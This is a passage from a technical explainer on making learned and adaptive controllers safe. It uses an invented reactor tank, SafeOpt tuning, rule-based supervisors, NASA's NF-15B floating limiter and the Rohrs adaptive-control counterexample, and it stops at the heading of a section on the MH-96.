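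The further 2 °C rise may also grow, because full cooling needs time to overcome the heat that the reaction is still producing, and a tank that warms twice as fast has more heat to overcome. If full cooling reduces the rate of rise by a constant amount each minute, the further rise grows with the square of the initial rate, so doubling that rate turns 2 °C into 8 °C. If the rate instead falls by a constant percentage each minute, the further rise only doubles, to 4 °C.

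| Assumption | Further rise | Margin | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest recorded rise | 2 °C | 7 °C | 88 °C |
| Double the rate, same further rise | 2 °C | 11.5 °C | 83.5 °C |
| Double the rate, further rise doubles | 4 °C | 13.5 °C | 81.5 °C |
| Double the rate, further rise quadruples | 8 °C | 17.5 °C | 77.5 °C |

A switching point of 77.5 °C lies within normal operation, so in that case the fallback isn't good enough and the plant needs faster cooling or a slower feed. A test at half the recorded rate, 0.75 °C a minute, helps to tell the cases apart. The further rise should be about 1 °C if it is proportional to the rate and 0.5 °C if it is proportional to the square of the rate. Sensor noise would blur a difference that small, so the test needs repeating. Both rules also underestimate the rise for a reaction that speeds up as it warms, and above some temperature full cooling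 may never stop the rise.

Process engineers make a similar calculation for automatic shutdowns. Gould (2025), in *Revamps 2025 Issue*, describes it as proving that the shutdown can make the system safe before failure conditions arrive. InstMC, the British professional body for measurement and control, discusses a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the time between the trip point and the harm. At 1.5 °C a minute, the tank takes 4 minutes 40 seconds to go from 88 to 95 °C, and the 3-minute response uses 64% of that. To meet the rule, the tank must take more than 6 minutes to reach 95 °C. It warms by more than 9 °C in that time, so the switching point must be below 86 °C. The rule is a judgement about how cautious to be and has no firm derivation, but the extra time allows for a response that slows with age.

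Engineers can recover some of the lost operating range by using the rate of warming as well as the temperature. The supervisor might hand over at 88 °C normally, but at 83.5 °C if the tank has warmed by more than 1.5 °C a minute over the last two minutes. This works if fast rises begin well below 83.5 °C, but fails if the tank warms slowly to 87 °C and then starts warming faster.

### Choosing safe trials with SafeOpt

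Engineers also have to choose settings, such as the fallback's gains, and without a model each candidate needs a trial on the plant. Bayesian optimisation can find a good setting in few trials. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) distinguish a constrained version, in which only the final setting has to satisfy the limits, from a safe version, in which every trial does. One of their examples of the safe version is a reactor that must never exceed a critical temperature.

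The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It predicts a safety measure for untested settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bound. For a setting *a*, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ are

$$\mu(a)=k(a)^{\top}(K+\sigma_\omega^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(a)=k(a,a)-k(a)^{\top}(K+\sigma_\omega^2 I)^{-1}k(a).$$

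Here *y* lists the results so far, σ_ω² is the variance of the measurement noise and *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix *K* holds the assumed similarity between each pair of tested settings, and the vector *k*(*a*) holds the similarity between *a* and each tested setting. A formula called the kernel gives these similarities, which fall as settings get further apart. Predictions therefore become less certain further from the tested settings.

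A setting qualifies for a trial only if its pessimistic bound is acceptable:

$$\mu(a)-\beta\,\sigma(a)\;\ge\; g_{\min}.$$

For the tank, the safety measure could be the gap between a trial's peak temperature and 95 °C, with a required minimum *g*_min of 5 °C and β = 2. Suppose engineers have tested a gain of 4 points per degree. At a gain of 3.5, the model predicts a gap of 8 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so the pessimistic bound is 6 °C and the trial may go ahead. At a gain of 2.5, it predicts the same gap with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so the bound is 4 °C and SafeOpt excludes the setting for now. If the trial at 3.5 goes as predicted, the standard deviation at 2.5 might fall to 1.2 °C, which would raise the bound to 5.6 °C and allow a trial at that setting.

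SafeOpt narrows the qualifying settings to those that might be the best or might extend the safe set, then tries the one with the widest error bounds.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version of the SafeOpt algorithm to tune two gains of a small four-rotor drone. They had no model of its built-in controller or of the time delays. In each trial the drone had to change position by 1 metre, and its performance was scored over 5 seconds. The algorithm chose among 10,000 combinations of gains, some of them certain to cause a crash. Starting from a stable but poor controller, it found a fast, smooth one in 30 trials, none of which fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with an unstable setting.

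In this experiment "safe" meant a performance score above a threshold, on the reasoning that unstable controllers usually score badly. The later *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) lets engineers define separate safety measures, which suits the tank better, since a controller can save coolant and still let the tank run too hot. SafeOpt also explores outward from the settings it starts with, and *GoSafe* (2021) points out that it can therefore find only the best setting connected to that initial safe set. *GoSafe* adds that applications of SafeOpt to control had varied the settings but ignored the plant's state. Trials that start at 78 °C don't show whether a gain can recover the tank from 88 °C.

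### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The error bounds are valid only if the safety measure changes smoothly with the settings. In the theory, a number called the norm describes how strongly a function varies, as judged by the chosen kernel, and engineers must supply an upper limit *B* on it. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the multiplier as

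$$\beta=B+\sqrt{\sigma_n\log\det(I+K/\sigma_n)-2\sigma_n\log\delta},$$

where σ_n describes the noise and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail. Few people calculate β this way. Stenger and colleagues, who reviewed 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimisation, found that most practical applications of the safe version simply set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. This often invalidates the guarantee, they note, though the result may still be usefully cautious. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used 2.

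*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured the consequences in simulation by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function. When β was calculated from the theory with a permitted failure probability of 1%, no run included an unsafe trial if the true norm was used, but 1,338 runs did if the norm was set too low, at 2.5. Fixing β at 2 led to unsafe trials in 2,862 runs. In a separate check on 100 artificial functions, the bounds with β = 2 failed for an average of 2,727 data sets in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The risk evidently depends heavily on the function, so a constant's success on one machine is weak evidence that it will be safe on another.

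Choosing a very high *B* isn't a good solution either, because SafeOpt may then be unable to accept any new setting. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently derive a reliable *B* from ordinary engineering knowledge.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from the trials instead. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the results so far and uses a high value from the range of their norms as the estimate. The estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 test functions, and the method tuned a real rotating pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. However, they acknowledge that the method assumes the real plant resembles the random functions.

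They also give an example of why this matters in control. An error multiplied by 0.9999 at every step shrinks towards zero, but one multiplied by 1.0001 grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, the first error is about 0.00005 of its original size, while the second has grown 22,000-fold. A tiny change in a gain can have the same effect near the edge of stability, so the smoothness assumption is least reliable there.

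*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes a rule that engineers can interpret more easily. They supply *L*, the most that the safety measure can change per unit of setting, and *E*, the largest measurement error. After a trial at *a* with result *y*, a new setting *a*′ is safe if

$$y-E-L\,|a-a'|\ge g_{\min}.$$

In the tank, suppose a trial leaves a gap of 9 °C, the error is at most 0.5 °C (*E*), and the gap changes by at most 4 °C per unit of gain (*L*). If the gap must be at least 5 °C, the next trial may change the gain by up to 0.875. The guarantee is certain if *L* and *E* are right. Fiedler and colleagues suggest getting *L* from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues object that *L* is about as hard to estimate as the norm, which is a fair objection when there is no trustworthy simulation. Still, an engineer can judge whether a figure in degrees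 per unit of gain is plausible, which nobody can do for a norm.

More recent work removes only some of the earlier assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles any noise that a computer can sample but still requires a known norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each iteration, given its own assumptions and an initial set of safe settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead controls the proportion of unsafe trials, which stayed below the target in its tests even with a badly chosen kernel. This is useful where an occasional failure is acceptable, but a 1% target would still allow the tank to overheat in one trial in a hundred.

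SafeOpt's search can add risk because it tries settings near the edge of the safe set. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) found that SafeOpt, when it adjusted its own model parameters, caused more constraint violations than the ordinary constrained method. Fixing those parameters reduced the violations but slowed the search, and the team chose the constrained method with extra safety measures for their real machine. On a plant without a model, it seems best to treat SafeOpt as a careful way to order trials and to rely on the fallback and an independent shutdown for protection.

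### Limits that go stale

A measured limit describes the plant on the day of the test. Deposits build up on cooling surfaces, valves wear and stick, a new supplier's material reacts faster, and coolant is warmer in August than in February. If wear delays full cooling from 3 minutes to 4, the temperature can peak at 96.5 °C after a handover at 88 °C, even if the supervisor works as designed. Handing over at 86 °C, as the rule of thumb suggests, would have left enough margin for this delay, with a peak of 94.5 °C.

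A good controller can hide such changes because it opens the valve further as deposits build up, keeping the temperature at 75 °C. Engineers should also track the valve opening, comparing days with the same feed and coolant temperature. If holding 75 °C took a 35% opening in spring and takes 45% now, the tank has lost some of its spare cooling capacity. A short monthly test, in which the fallback opens the valve fully from 76 °C, shows directly whether the response has slowed. A second thermometer helps reveal sensor drift.

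Seasons are predictable, so engineers can measure separate limits for warm and cold coolant or use the summer limit all year. Stenger and colleagues describe a version of Bayesian optimisation that takes such conditions as an input and calculates the safe set only for the current conditions. If the material changes, engineers need to run new laboratory tests before reusing the old envelope.

Old trials can mislead SafeOpt in the same way, because it treats their results as still valid. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) addresses plants that change during tuning. The researchers altered a drone's inner controller partway through a series of flights, and their algorithm could return to a backup controller with the manufacturer's gains.

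Every real handover also gives engineers a measurement without a separate test. If the tank is warming at 1 °C a minute when the fallback takes over at 88 °C, the temperature should peak at about 92 °C, based on the earlier figures. A peak of 94 °C breaks no limit, but the 2 °C difference is well outside the sensor error, and engineers should lower the switching point until they know the reason.

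## Rules that constrain and override the controller

To protect the tank, a program must compare each new reading with the switching point and act on the result. The supervisor needs several such rules, because a temperature threshold alone doesn't handle a missing reading or a valve that moves too fast. Most rules need no model while they run, but their thresholds must come from tests, records or a simulator.

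### What each kind of rule can prevent

A clamp, such as the earlier limit of 20 to 80% on the tank's valve, stops the learned controller from shutting off the coolant, but it also alters good commands outside that range. Nobody will notice these changes unless the software records them.

A rate limit restricts how far the valve can move between readings. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the valve is at 35%. If the learned controller fails and commands 0%, the valve takes 30 seconds to reach the clamp at 20%, which gives a monitor three readings to detect the fault. The limit also slows an emergency opening. It adds delay to the feedback loop, which can make the temperature oscillate.

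An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds, or forces an action when a condition occurs. For example, an interlock might keep the feed valve shut unless a flow switch detects coolant. This prevents feed from flowing without coolant, whatever the learned controller does, unless the switch sticks in the "flowing" position. Interlocks don't prevent bad combinations that their designers didn't list.

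Some limits make sense only in one operating mode. A minimum valve opening of 20% suits production but would slow the heating of a cold tank at start-up. Making the limit depend on the mode solves this, but the wrong limit may apply if an operator leaves the system in cleaning mode when production starts. Having the supervisor infer the mode from measurements is safer. For instance, it can apply the production limits whenever feed is flowing.

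### An ordered rule set for the tank

Rules can conflict, so engineers rank them and let a higher rule veto a lower one. With a switching point of 86 °C, a short set for the invented tank might be:

1. If the temperature reading is missing or the coolant flow is below its minimum, stop the feed and open the valve fully.
2. If the temperature is 86 °C or more, stop the feed and hand the valve to the fallback, which opens it fully.
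3. If unreacted material is building up, stop the feed and keep the valve at 40% or less, so that the tank stays warm enough to use the material up.
4. In production, keep the valve between 20 and 80%.
5. Move the valve by no more than 5 points per reading.

The program works down the list and narrows the range of permitted openings with each rule. If no opening satisfies both a rule and the rules above it, the program picks the opening that satisfies the higher rules and comes closest to satisfying the lower one. The program then sets the valve to the permitted opening nearest to the learned controller's proposal.

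Suppose unreacted material is building up, the tank is at 74 °C, the valve is at 38% and the learned controller proposes 55%. Rule 3 permits 0 to 40%, rule 4 permits 20 to 80% and rule 5 permits 33 to 43%. All three permit 33 to 40%, so the valve goes to 40%. A few minutes later the material starts reacting faster and the tank reaches 86 °C. Rule 2 now requires 100%, while rule 3 permits at most 40%. Rule 2 ranks higher, so the valve opens fully. This order is right because the tank could pass 95 °C within minutes, whereas stopping the feed keeps the amount of unreacted material from growing.

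If the program applied the rules one after another, rule 2 would set the valve to 100%, rule 3 would cut it back to 40%, and the tank would keep heating. Ranking the rate limit above rule 2 would also be a mistake, because the valve would need two minutes to open from 40 to 100%. At the fastest recorded rise of 1.5 °C a minute, the delay could add 3 °C to a worst-case peak of 93 °C and take the tank past its limit.

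When the tank has cooled and the fallback stops controlling the valve, rule 3 applies again. The rate limit ranks last, so the valve drops from 100% to 40% in one step. Engineers could prevent this jump by applying the rate limit only when the valve is closing and ranking it just below rule 2.

### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy rules avoid sudden jumps by letting a condition be partly true. Let *w* be the degree to which the tank is warm, rising evenly from 0 at 80 °C to 1 at 86 °C. Let *f* be the degree to which it is heating fast, rising from 0 at 0.5 °C a minute to 1 at 1.5 °C a minute. Three rules set the minimum valve opening: 20% if the tank is not warm, 60% if it is warm but not heating fast, and 100% if it is warm and heating fast. Weighting each by how far it applies gives

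$$u_{\min}=20(1-w)+60\,w(1-f)+100\,wf .$$

At 83 °C and 1 °C a minute, *w* and *f* are both 0.5 and the minimum opening is 50%.

Blending can cause oscillations of its own, because a gradual limit can act as an aggressive controller. When the tank is heating fast, the minimum rises by 80 points over 6 °C, or about 13 points per degree, which is more than three times the gain of 4 used earlier for the PID loop. Blending also needs more thresholds, and someone has to justify each one. The tank would still need rule 2, because the formula permits 60% at 86 °C when the temperature is rising slowly.

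### A network that learned in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme used rules to constrain and override a neural network that kept learning in flight on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15B. The aircraft's normal flight computers had four redundant channels. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the network ran on a single-string research computer, with no duplicate to check it or take over. This made the system simpler, but a fault in that computer could send a wrong command to the controls. The team therefore put limits and safety monitors on the flight-critical processors, which could disconnect the network and return to the conventional control laws.

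The conventional part of the controller calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick, used a simplified aerodynamic model to choose the control surface positions, and corrected the remaining error with a PID loop. The network added a further correction *U*_ad:

$$U_{ad}=W^{\top}B_a,\qquad \dot W=-G\,(U_{err}B_a+L\,|U_{err}|\,W).$$

Here *B*ₐ lists the network's inputs, such as the pitch error, and *W* holds the weight on each input. *G* sets how fast the weights change in response to the error signal *U*_err, and the *L* term keeps them from growing too large. Changing these weights is mathematically equivalent to changing the controller's gains, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) point out in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. So the network was closer to an adaptive controller, which changes its own gains by a fixed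 formula, than to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The team limited the network's learning by capping the size of each weight and using dead zones to make the network ignore small errors. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

### From a fixed envelope to a floating limiter

The team worried most about hardovers, faulty commands that move a control surface rapidly and hold it there. The pilot required that disconnecting the network never cause more than 2 g of vertical or 0.5 g of sideways acceleration beyond steady flight. The team also wanted structural loads to stay below 80% of the design limit.

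The first monitor was a fixed envelope that disconnected the network if any monitored measurement left its allowed range, such as −4 to 12° for angle of attack or 15,000 to 35,000 feet for altitude. It failed in simulation. After a pitch hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration was unacceptable but stayed within the monitor's limit, so the monitor did not disconnect the network.

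The team's solution was to monitor the network's commands, which change before the aircraft does. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, describe the resulting floating limiter. It places a moving window around the command *s*, with upper and lower bounds

$$U_n=\min(s_n+\Delta,\;U_{n-1}+R\,\delta t),\qquad L_n=\max(s_n-\Delta,\;L_{n-1}-R\,\delta t),$$

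where Δ is the distance from the command to each bound when the window is centred, *R* is the drift rate and δ*t* is the time step. Within the window the command can change as fast as it likes. If it keeps going in one direction faster than *R*, it reaches a bound, and the limiter holds it there. At that moment a counter starts and the network receives a signal to stop learning, since it would otherwise adjust its weights to errors that the limiter was causing. If the command stays at the bound for a set persistence time, the monitor disconnects the network.

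Larson and colleagues used three drift rates. The limiter was tight when the network had just engaged, looser for 3 seconds after a simulated failure began, and then changed again so that the network could compensate for the failure. These were the values for a tail surface stuck in its normal position:

| Axis | Δ (deg/s²) | Drift rate *R*: engaged, transition, settled (deg/s³) | Range limit (deg/s²) | Persistence time |
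|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 52 | 1, 50, 90 | 300 | 0.10 s |
| Roll | 200 | 1, 150, 500 | 775 | 0.25 s |
| Yaw | 0.10 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.25 s |

Suppose the network has just engaged and its pitch command jumps from 0 to 200 deg/s². The window's upper bound is at 52 deg/s² and rises by only 0.1 deg/s² in 0.1 seconds. The flight controls therefore receive about a quarter of the faulty command for 0.1 seconds, and then the conventional control laws take over. A fault that grew by 1 deg/s² every second would never reach the window's upper bound. The range limit would catch that fault, but only after five minutes.

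In simulations of a destabilising canard failure, a hardover produced a peak of about 2.5 g with the floating limiter and 11 g without it. Without the limiter, the forward fuselage carried over 200% of its design limit load. With a stuck tail surface, the peaks were 2.5 g with the limiter and 8.5 g without it. The team inserted a hardover at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. They did not fly conditions in which the load exceeded 80% of the limit, unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs showed a lower load.

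The limiter was too sensitive in a few simulated cases with the largest failures, disconnecting the network within a few time steps of engagement. These disconnections stopped when the team replaced the programmed stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's poor stability. The limiter's low rate of needless disconnections therefore depended partly on the pilot's skill.

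The original, more elaborate design by Napolitano and colleagues sorted abnormal situations into nine categories, including sensor failures, poor tracking and excessive network activity. Each category had a green or red flag, and three also had an intermediate yellow flag. A red flag returned the aircraft to the conventional control laws. A yellow flag during a simulated failure removed the failure but kept the network running. The researchers considered 36 signals for tracking and network activity and found none redundant, since any of them could be the first to reveal a fault. They still cut the set to six to make validation easier, accepting slower detection or more false alarms.

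Although the floating limiter contains no model of the aircraft, its thresholds came from a simulator that matched the flight data well. Engineers without such a simulator could copy the method but would have to find the thresholds by testing cautiously.

### What happened in flight

In early 2006, two pilots flew an aircraft in formation while its flight computer held one tail surface still to simulate a failure. Pitch commands then had half their normal effect and also rolled the aircraft. The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), with anything below 4 counting as good. Without the failure, they gave 2s and 3s. With the failure and no learning by the network, one pilot first gave a 6 and a 5, but on a later flight he gave two 3s with the same failure. He had evidently learned to compensate for it, which left the network less to improve.

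Turning the network on brought no consistent improvement. In one case it cut the unwanted roll from a pitch command by about 30%, and the pilot found the aircraft more responsive. But the other pilot gave sideways control a poor rating of 7 in two of his three tests, because his corrections and the aircraft's response began to reinforce each other, rolling the aircraft back and forth.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch controls. They calculated that raising one of the roll weights to its limit would have restored a normal response. The network never made this change because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent too much learning. A smaller dead zone would help in this case but would also make the network react to minor errors. The weight limits may also have prevented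 needed learning, since one pitch weight reached its maximum and a higher limit might have allowed better tracking.

The floating limiter detects commands that persist in one direction. It was not designed for oscillatory faults, in which the command keeps reversing.

In a second series of flights, the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack, and the network did better. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the gain margin, which is how much the loop gain (how strongly the feedback reacts to an error) can change before the aircraft becomes unstable. At the most severe setting flown with the network on, the loop gain could fall by 44% with the network and 18% without it.

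The weights did not settle when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre. One weight reached its limit, and the loop gain kept rising. A higher gain reduces tracking error, the only signal the network learns from, but it can eventually make the airframe vibrate. The limits capped each weight separately and did not measure how close the aircraft was to instability.

These flights are good evidence about the weight limits and dead zones, which visibly shaped the results. The evidence that the floating limiter protects against hardovers is weaker because it comes from simulation.

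### A supervisor whose rules never fired

*Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people can misread a supervisor's effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a driving model that takes camera images, laser scans and written instructions and outputs a path for a simulated car. They mainly studied rewriting the instructions to link hazards to the planned manoeuvre, for example by telling the car to turn left but yield to a pedestrian first. They also added a supervisor based on the Simplex architecture.

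The supervisor had two switching rules. The first required the planned path to bend at least 20° to the correct side when the route called for a turn. It applied only before the car entered the junction, because a correct path looks straighter from a car that is already turning and would have caused false alarms. The second required the car to exceed 0.1 metres per second within about 1.5 seconds of applying the throttle. After a violation of either rule, a cautious rule-based driver took over for at least a second.

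Neither rule fired in tests on 16 routes in 8 simulated towns, with each set-up repeated five times. The supervisor still changed the car's behaviour because it always clamped steering and throttle, even when it accepted the planned path. When the researchers combined it with the rewritten instructions, the driving score fell. They attribute this to the clamp cutting short evasive manoeuvres prompted by the better instructions.

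Engineers who looked only at the scores might have blamed the switching rules, while counting only handovers would have led them to conclude that the supervisor did nothing. They should therefore log every clamped command as an intervention and test the clamps and the switching rules separately. The absence of handovers is also weak evidence about whether the switching rules work, because the driving model may never have made the two mistakes they target, or the rules may have been too loose to catch them.

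### Turning written laboratory rules into guards

Many safety rules exist only as sentences in manuals. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn these sentences into run-time guards for laboratory robots. For example, the model converts the rule that hydrochloric acid must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite into a structured record that lists the two substances, the relevant actions (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check, the severity and the response. A compiler turns the record into a guard, which checks each action the robot's controller proposes, then passes, modifies or blocks it.

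In a simulated laboratory called LabUtopia, the guards intervened in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the robot's task success rate did not fall. The low intervention rate could mean that the controller was safe or that the guards missed most dangers. The violation counts cannot show which, because the program that ran the guards also logged the interventions and violations. If no rule covers a dangerous action, the guard allows it and the log shows no violation. An independent check would need a separate observer or known hazards planted in the test.

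Unsafe events occurred at a rate of 39.5% with guards built by an untuned language model, 34.2% with guards built by simple pattern matching, and 23.8% with guards built by the finished system. These figures do not compare a guarded robot with an unguarded one. For rules from sources it had not seen in training, even the finished system reproduced the condition to be checked exactly in only 23.1% of cases, though a differently worded condition can sometimes have the same effect. Its compiler rejects records that it cannot turn into a working guard. This is better than running a faulty guard, but somebody then has to enforce the rejected rule in another way.

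A language model could help by drafting rules for the tank from the operating manual. An engineer should check each rule against cases with known answers before letting it affect the valve.

### Why industry separates protection from control

Process plants usually put their most important rules in a separate system. The international standard IEC 61511 covers the automatic safety systems that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. The ordinary control system is exempt from the standard's strict requirements only if it is separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. The standard also bars engineers from crediting an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by more than a factor of ten.

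The main reason is that a shared part can disable control and protection together. Suppose the tank's controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and a separate shutdown fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, they coincide about once in 1,000 years. But suppose the two systems share a thermometer, and one controller failure in ten happens because that thermometer sticks at 78 °C. The shutdown then reads 78 °C too and does nothing, however good its program is, so the tank overheats about once in 100 years from this cause alone.

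Separation also makes changes easier to manage. A team may retrain a learned controller every month, and each update to shared software could alter a safety rule by accident. In the tank, rules 3 to 5 can run on the same hardware as the learned controller, since they mostly guide normal operation. Rules 1 and 2 belong on separate hardware with its own thermometer and its own way to stop the feed and open the coolant supply. The NF-15B had partial separation. Its monitors ran on different processors from the network, but the network and the conventional control laws moved the same control surfaces.

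### What rules miss

A rule can use only what the supervisor measures. The tank's thermometer might read 80 °C while a poorly stirred corner is at 92 °C, and no temperature rule would respond to the hotter corner. Simulated tests tend to hide this problem. LabGuard's guards can read the contents, amount and temperature of each simulated container, while a real robot may encounter an unlabelled beaker. Engineers can add sensors or choose more cautious thresholds, but first they have to realise that the unmeasured variable matters.

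Permitted commands can also be harmful in combination. A 25% valve opening and a full feed are each acceptable, but together they may overheat the tank. Engineers can write a rule that ties the minimum opening to the feed rate, but this becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. The chiller controller described earlier chose 12 settings, which make 66 pairs, not counting groups of three. Combinations over time are even harder to handle. Rules 4 and 5 allow a learned controller to swing the valve from 20 to 80% and back every four minutes. If this matches the tank's natural rhythm, the temperature swings will grow. Detecting that requires a monitor that looks at a series of readings.

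Rules can also have exceptions that nobody wrote down. Suppose operators clean the empty tank with water at 88 °C. Rule 2 opens the coolant valve and ruins the cleaning, so they switch the rule off, and one day they forget to switch it back on. The rule's author had assumed that a hot tank always contains reacting material. A cleaning mode that locks the feed shut would remove the need for a bypass. For exceptions that engineers have not foreseen, a bypass should expire automatically after a set time. It should also leave a record, because frequent bypasses are a sign that the rule doesn't fit how people use the plant.

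## Limits on adaptive gains

A clamp limits each command but not how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Engineers choose the gains of a conventional controller in advance and can check them, whereas an adaptive controller can raise its own gains during operation, as the NF-15B's network did.

### Why a rising gain can destabilise a plant

Suppose the tank's temperature swings every four minutes. The tank takes time to heat and cool, so its temperature lags the valve by about a quarter of a cycle. If the coolant also takes a minute to arrive, the total lag is half a cycle. Cooling meant for the hot half of the cycle then arrives in the cold half and makes it colder. The oscillation dies out if each correction produces a smaller swing than the one before, but above a certain gain the swings grow.

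In a model that leaves out the one-minute delay, there is no such limit, and a higher gain is always better. Engineers call the delays, vibrations and actuator lags missing from a model its unmodelled dynamics. They can destroy a vehicle even when the gains are fixed. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes the loss of a Conestoga rocket in 1995, whose designers had the wrong frequency for the bending of its body. The controller and the bending reinforced each other until the steering actuators ran out of hydraulic fluid. An adaptive controller adds the risk that a gain safe at launch becomes unsafe later.

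### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Early stability proofs for adaptive controllers assumed that the plant had no unmodelled dynamics. In the 1980s, Rohrs and colleagues used a small simulated example to show that these controllers can become unstable when this assumption is false.

The designer in their example believes that the plant obeys *ẏ* = −*y* + 2*u*, where *u* is the command and *y* the output. The output should follow a reference model, *ẏ*ₘ = −3*y*ₘ + 3*r*, where *r* is the target. The controller is *u* = *k*ᵣ*r* − *k*ᵧ*y*, which gives exactly the desired response if *k*ᵣ = 1.5 and *k*ᵧ = 1. It starts from other values and adjusts them using the error *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ:

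$$\dot k_y=\gamma\,e\,y,\qquad \dot k_r=-\gamma\,e\,r,$$

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The stability proof uses the quantity

$$V=\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac1\gamma\big[(k_y-1)^2+(k_r-1.5)^2\big].$$

For the assumed plant, *V* changes at the rate −3*e*², so it never grows. The error and both gains therefore stay bounded however large γ is.

The real plant has an extra component between the command and the rest of the plant. What arrives is not *u* but *v*, where *v̈* + 30*v̇* + 229*v* = 229*u*. This component settles within a fraction of a second, so leaving it out of the model seems reasonable. With it, the loop's characteristic equation becomes

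$$s^3+31s^2+259s+229+458\,k_y=0,$$

and a standard test shows that a loop with fixed gains is stable only if 229 + 458*k*ᵧ is less than 31 × 259. The limit on *k*ᵧ is about 17, where the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles a second. The correct gain of 1 is nowhere near this limit.

Rohrs and colleagues held the target at 2 and added a small oscillation, 0.5 sin(16.1*t*), to the measured output. The output settled close to 2 and seemed well controlled for a while, but then it diverged.

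The formula for *k*ᵧ causes this. Once the output has settled, *y* = 2 + *n* and *e* = *n*, where *n* is the remaining oscillation. The average of *e* × *y* equals the average of *n*², which is always positive, so *k*ᵧ keeps rising. The other gain rises with it and keeps the average output at 2. Any pair with *k*ᵣ = *k*ᵧ + 0.5 holds the output there, so the average error does not show that the gains are far too high. By a rough calculation with γ = 1, *k*ᵧ rises by about 0.07 per second at first, then faster, and reaches the limit after a little over a minute.

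A plant that runs steadily for months is in a similar position. The tank's error at 75 °C is mostly sensor noise, which contains little information about the right gain, but a formula of this kind still adjusts the gain in response to it.

### Four ways to restrain a gain

Projection puts hard bounds on the gain. The formula runs as before, except that it cannot push the gain past a bound:

$$\dot k=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k=k_{\max}\text{ and }\gamma e y>0,\ \text{or } k=k_{\min}\text{ and }\gamma e y<0,\\ \gamma e y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

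With an upper bound of 5 on *k*ᵧ, the gain in the example stops there, *k*ᵣ settles near 5.5 and the output stays near 2. However, the bound has to be below 17, and someone who knew only the assumed plant could not have calculated that number.

Leakage pulls the gain back towards a nominal value *k*₀:

$$\dot k=\gamma e y-\sigma(k-k_0).$$

With *k*₀ = 1, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 on the feedback gain, the upward drift and the downward pull from leakage balance at a gain of about 2.8. But the oscillation and the drift both grow as the gain approaches 17, so if σ is below about 0.06, the pull never balances the drift and the loop still becomes unstable. Leakage also leaves some error when the plant really has changed. For example, if the plant now requires a gain of 3, leakage keeps pulling the gain below 3.

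A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small:

$$\dot k=\begin{cases}\gamma e y & \text{if } |e|>e_0,\\ 0 & \text{if } |e|\le e_0.\end{cases}$$

The oscillation in the example has an amplitude of about 0.53, so a threshold *e*₀ of 0.6 would stop the drift, but it would also make the controller ignore a real error of up to 30% of the target. The NF-15B's dead zone similarly kept the network from correcting a roll oscillation.

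The last remedy limits the speed of adaptation, either with a smaller γ or with a cap *R* on the rate of change:

$$\dot k=\max\big(-R,\;\min(R,\;\gamma e y)\big).$$

Lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 only delays the failure, because the gain still reaches the limit after about 12 minutes. That could be long enough for a short flight, and it gives a monitor more time, but it doesn't protect a tank that runs all year.

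Of the four, only bounds hold regardless of the error signal, so they seem the natural starting point. The other three reduce how often the gain reaches its bounds.

### The MH-96 and its search for the highest usable gain

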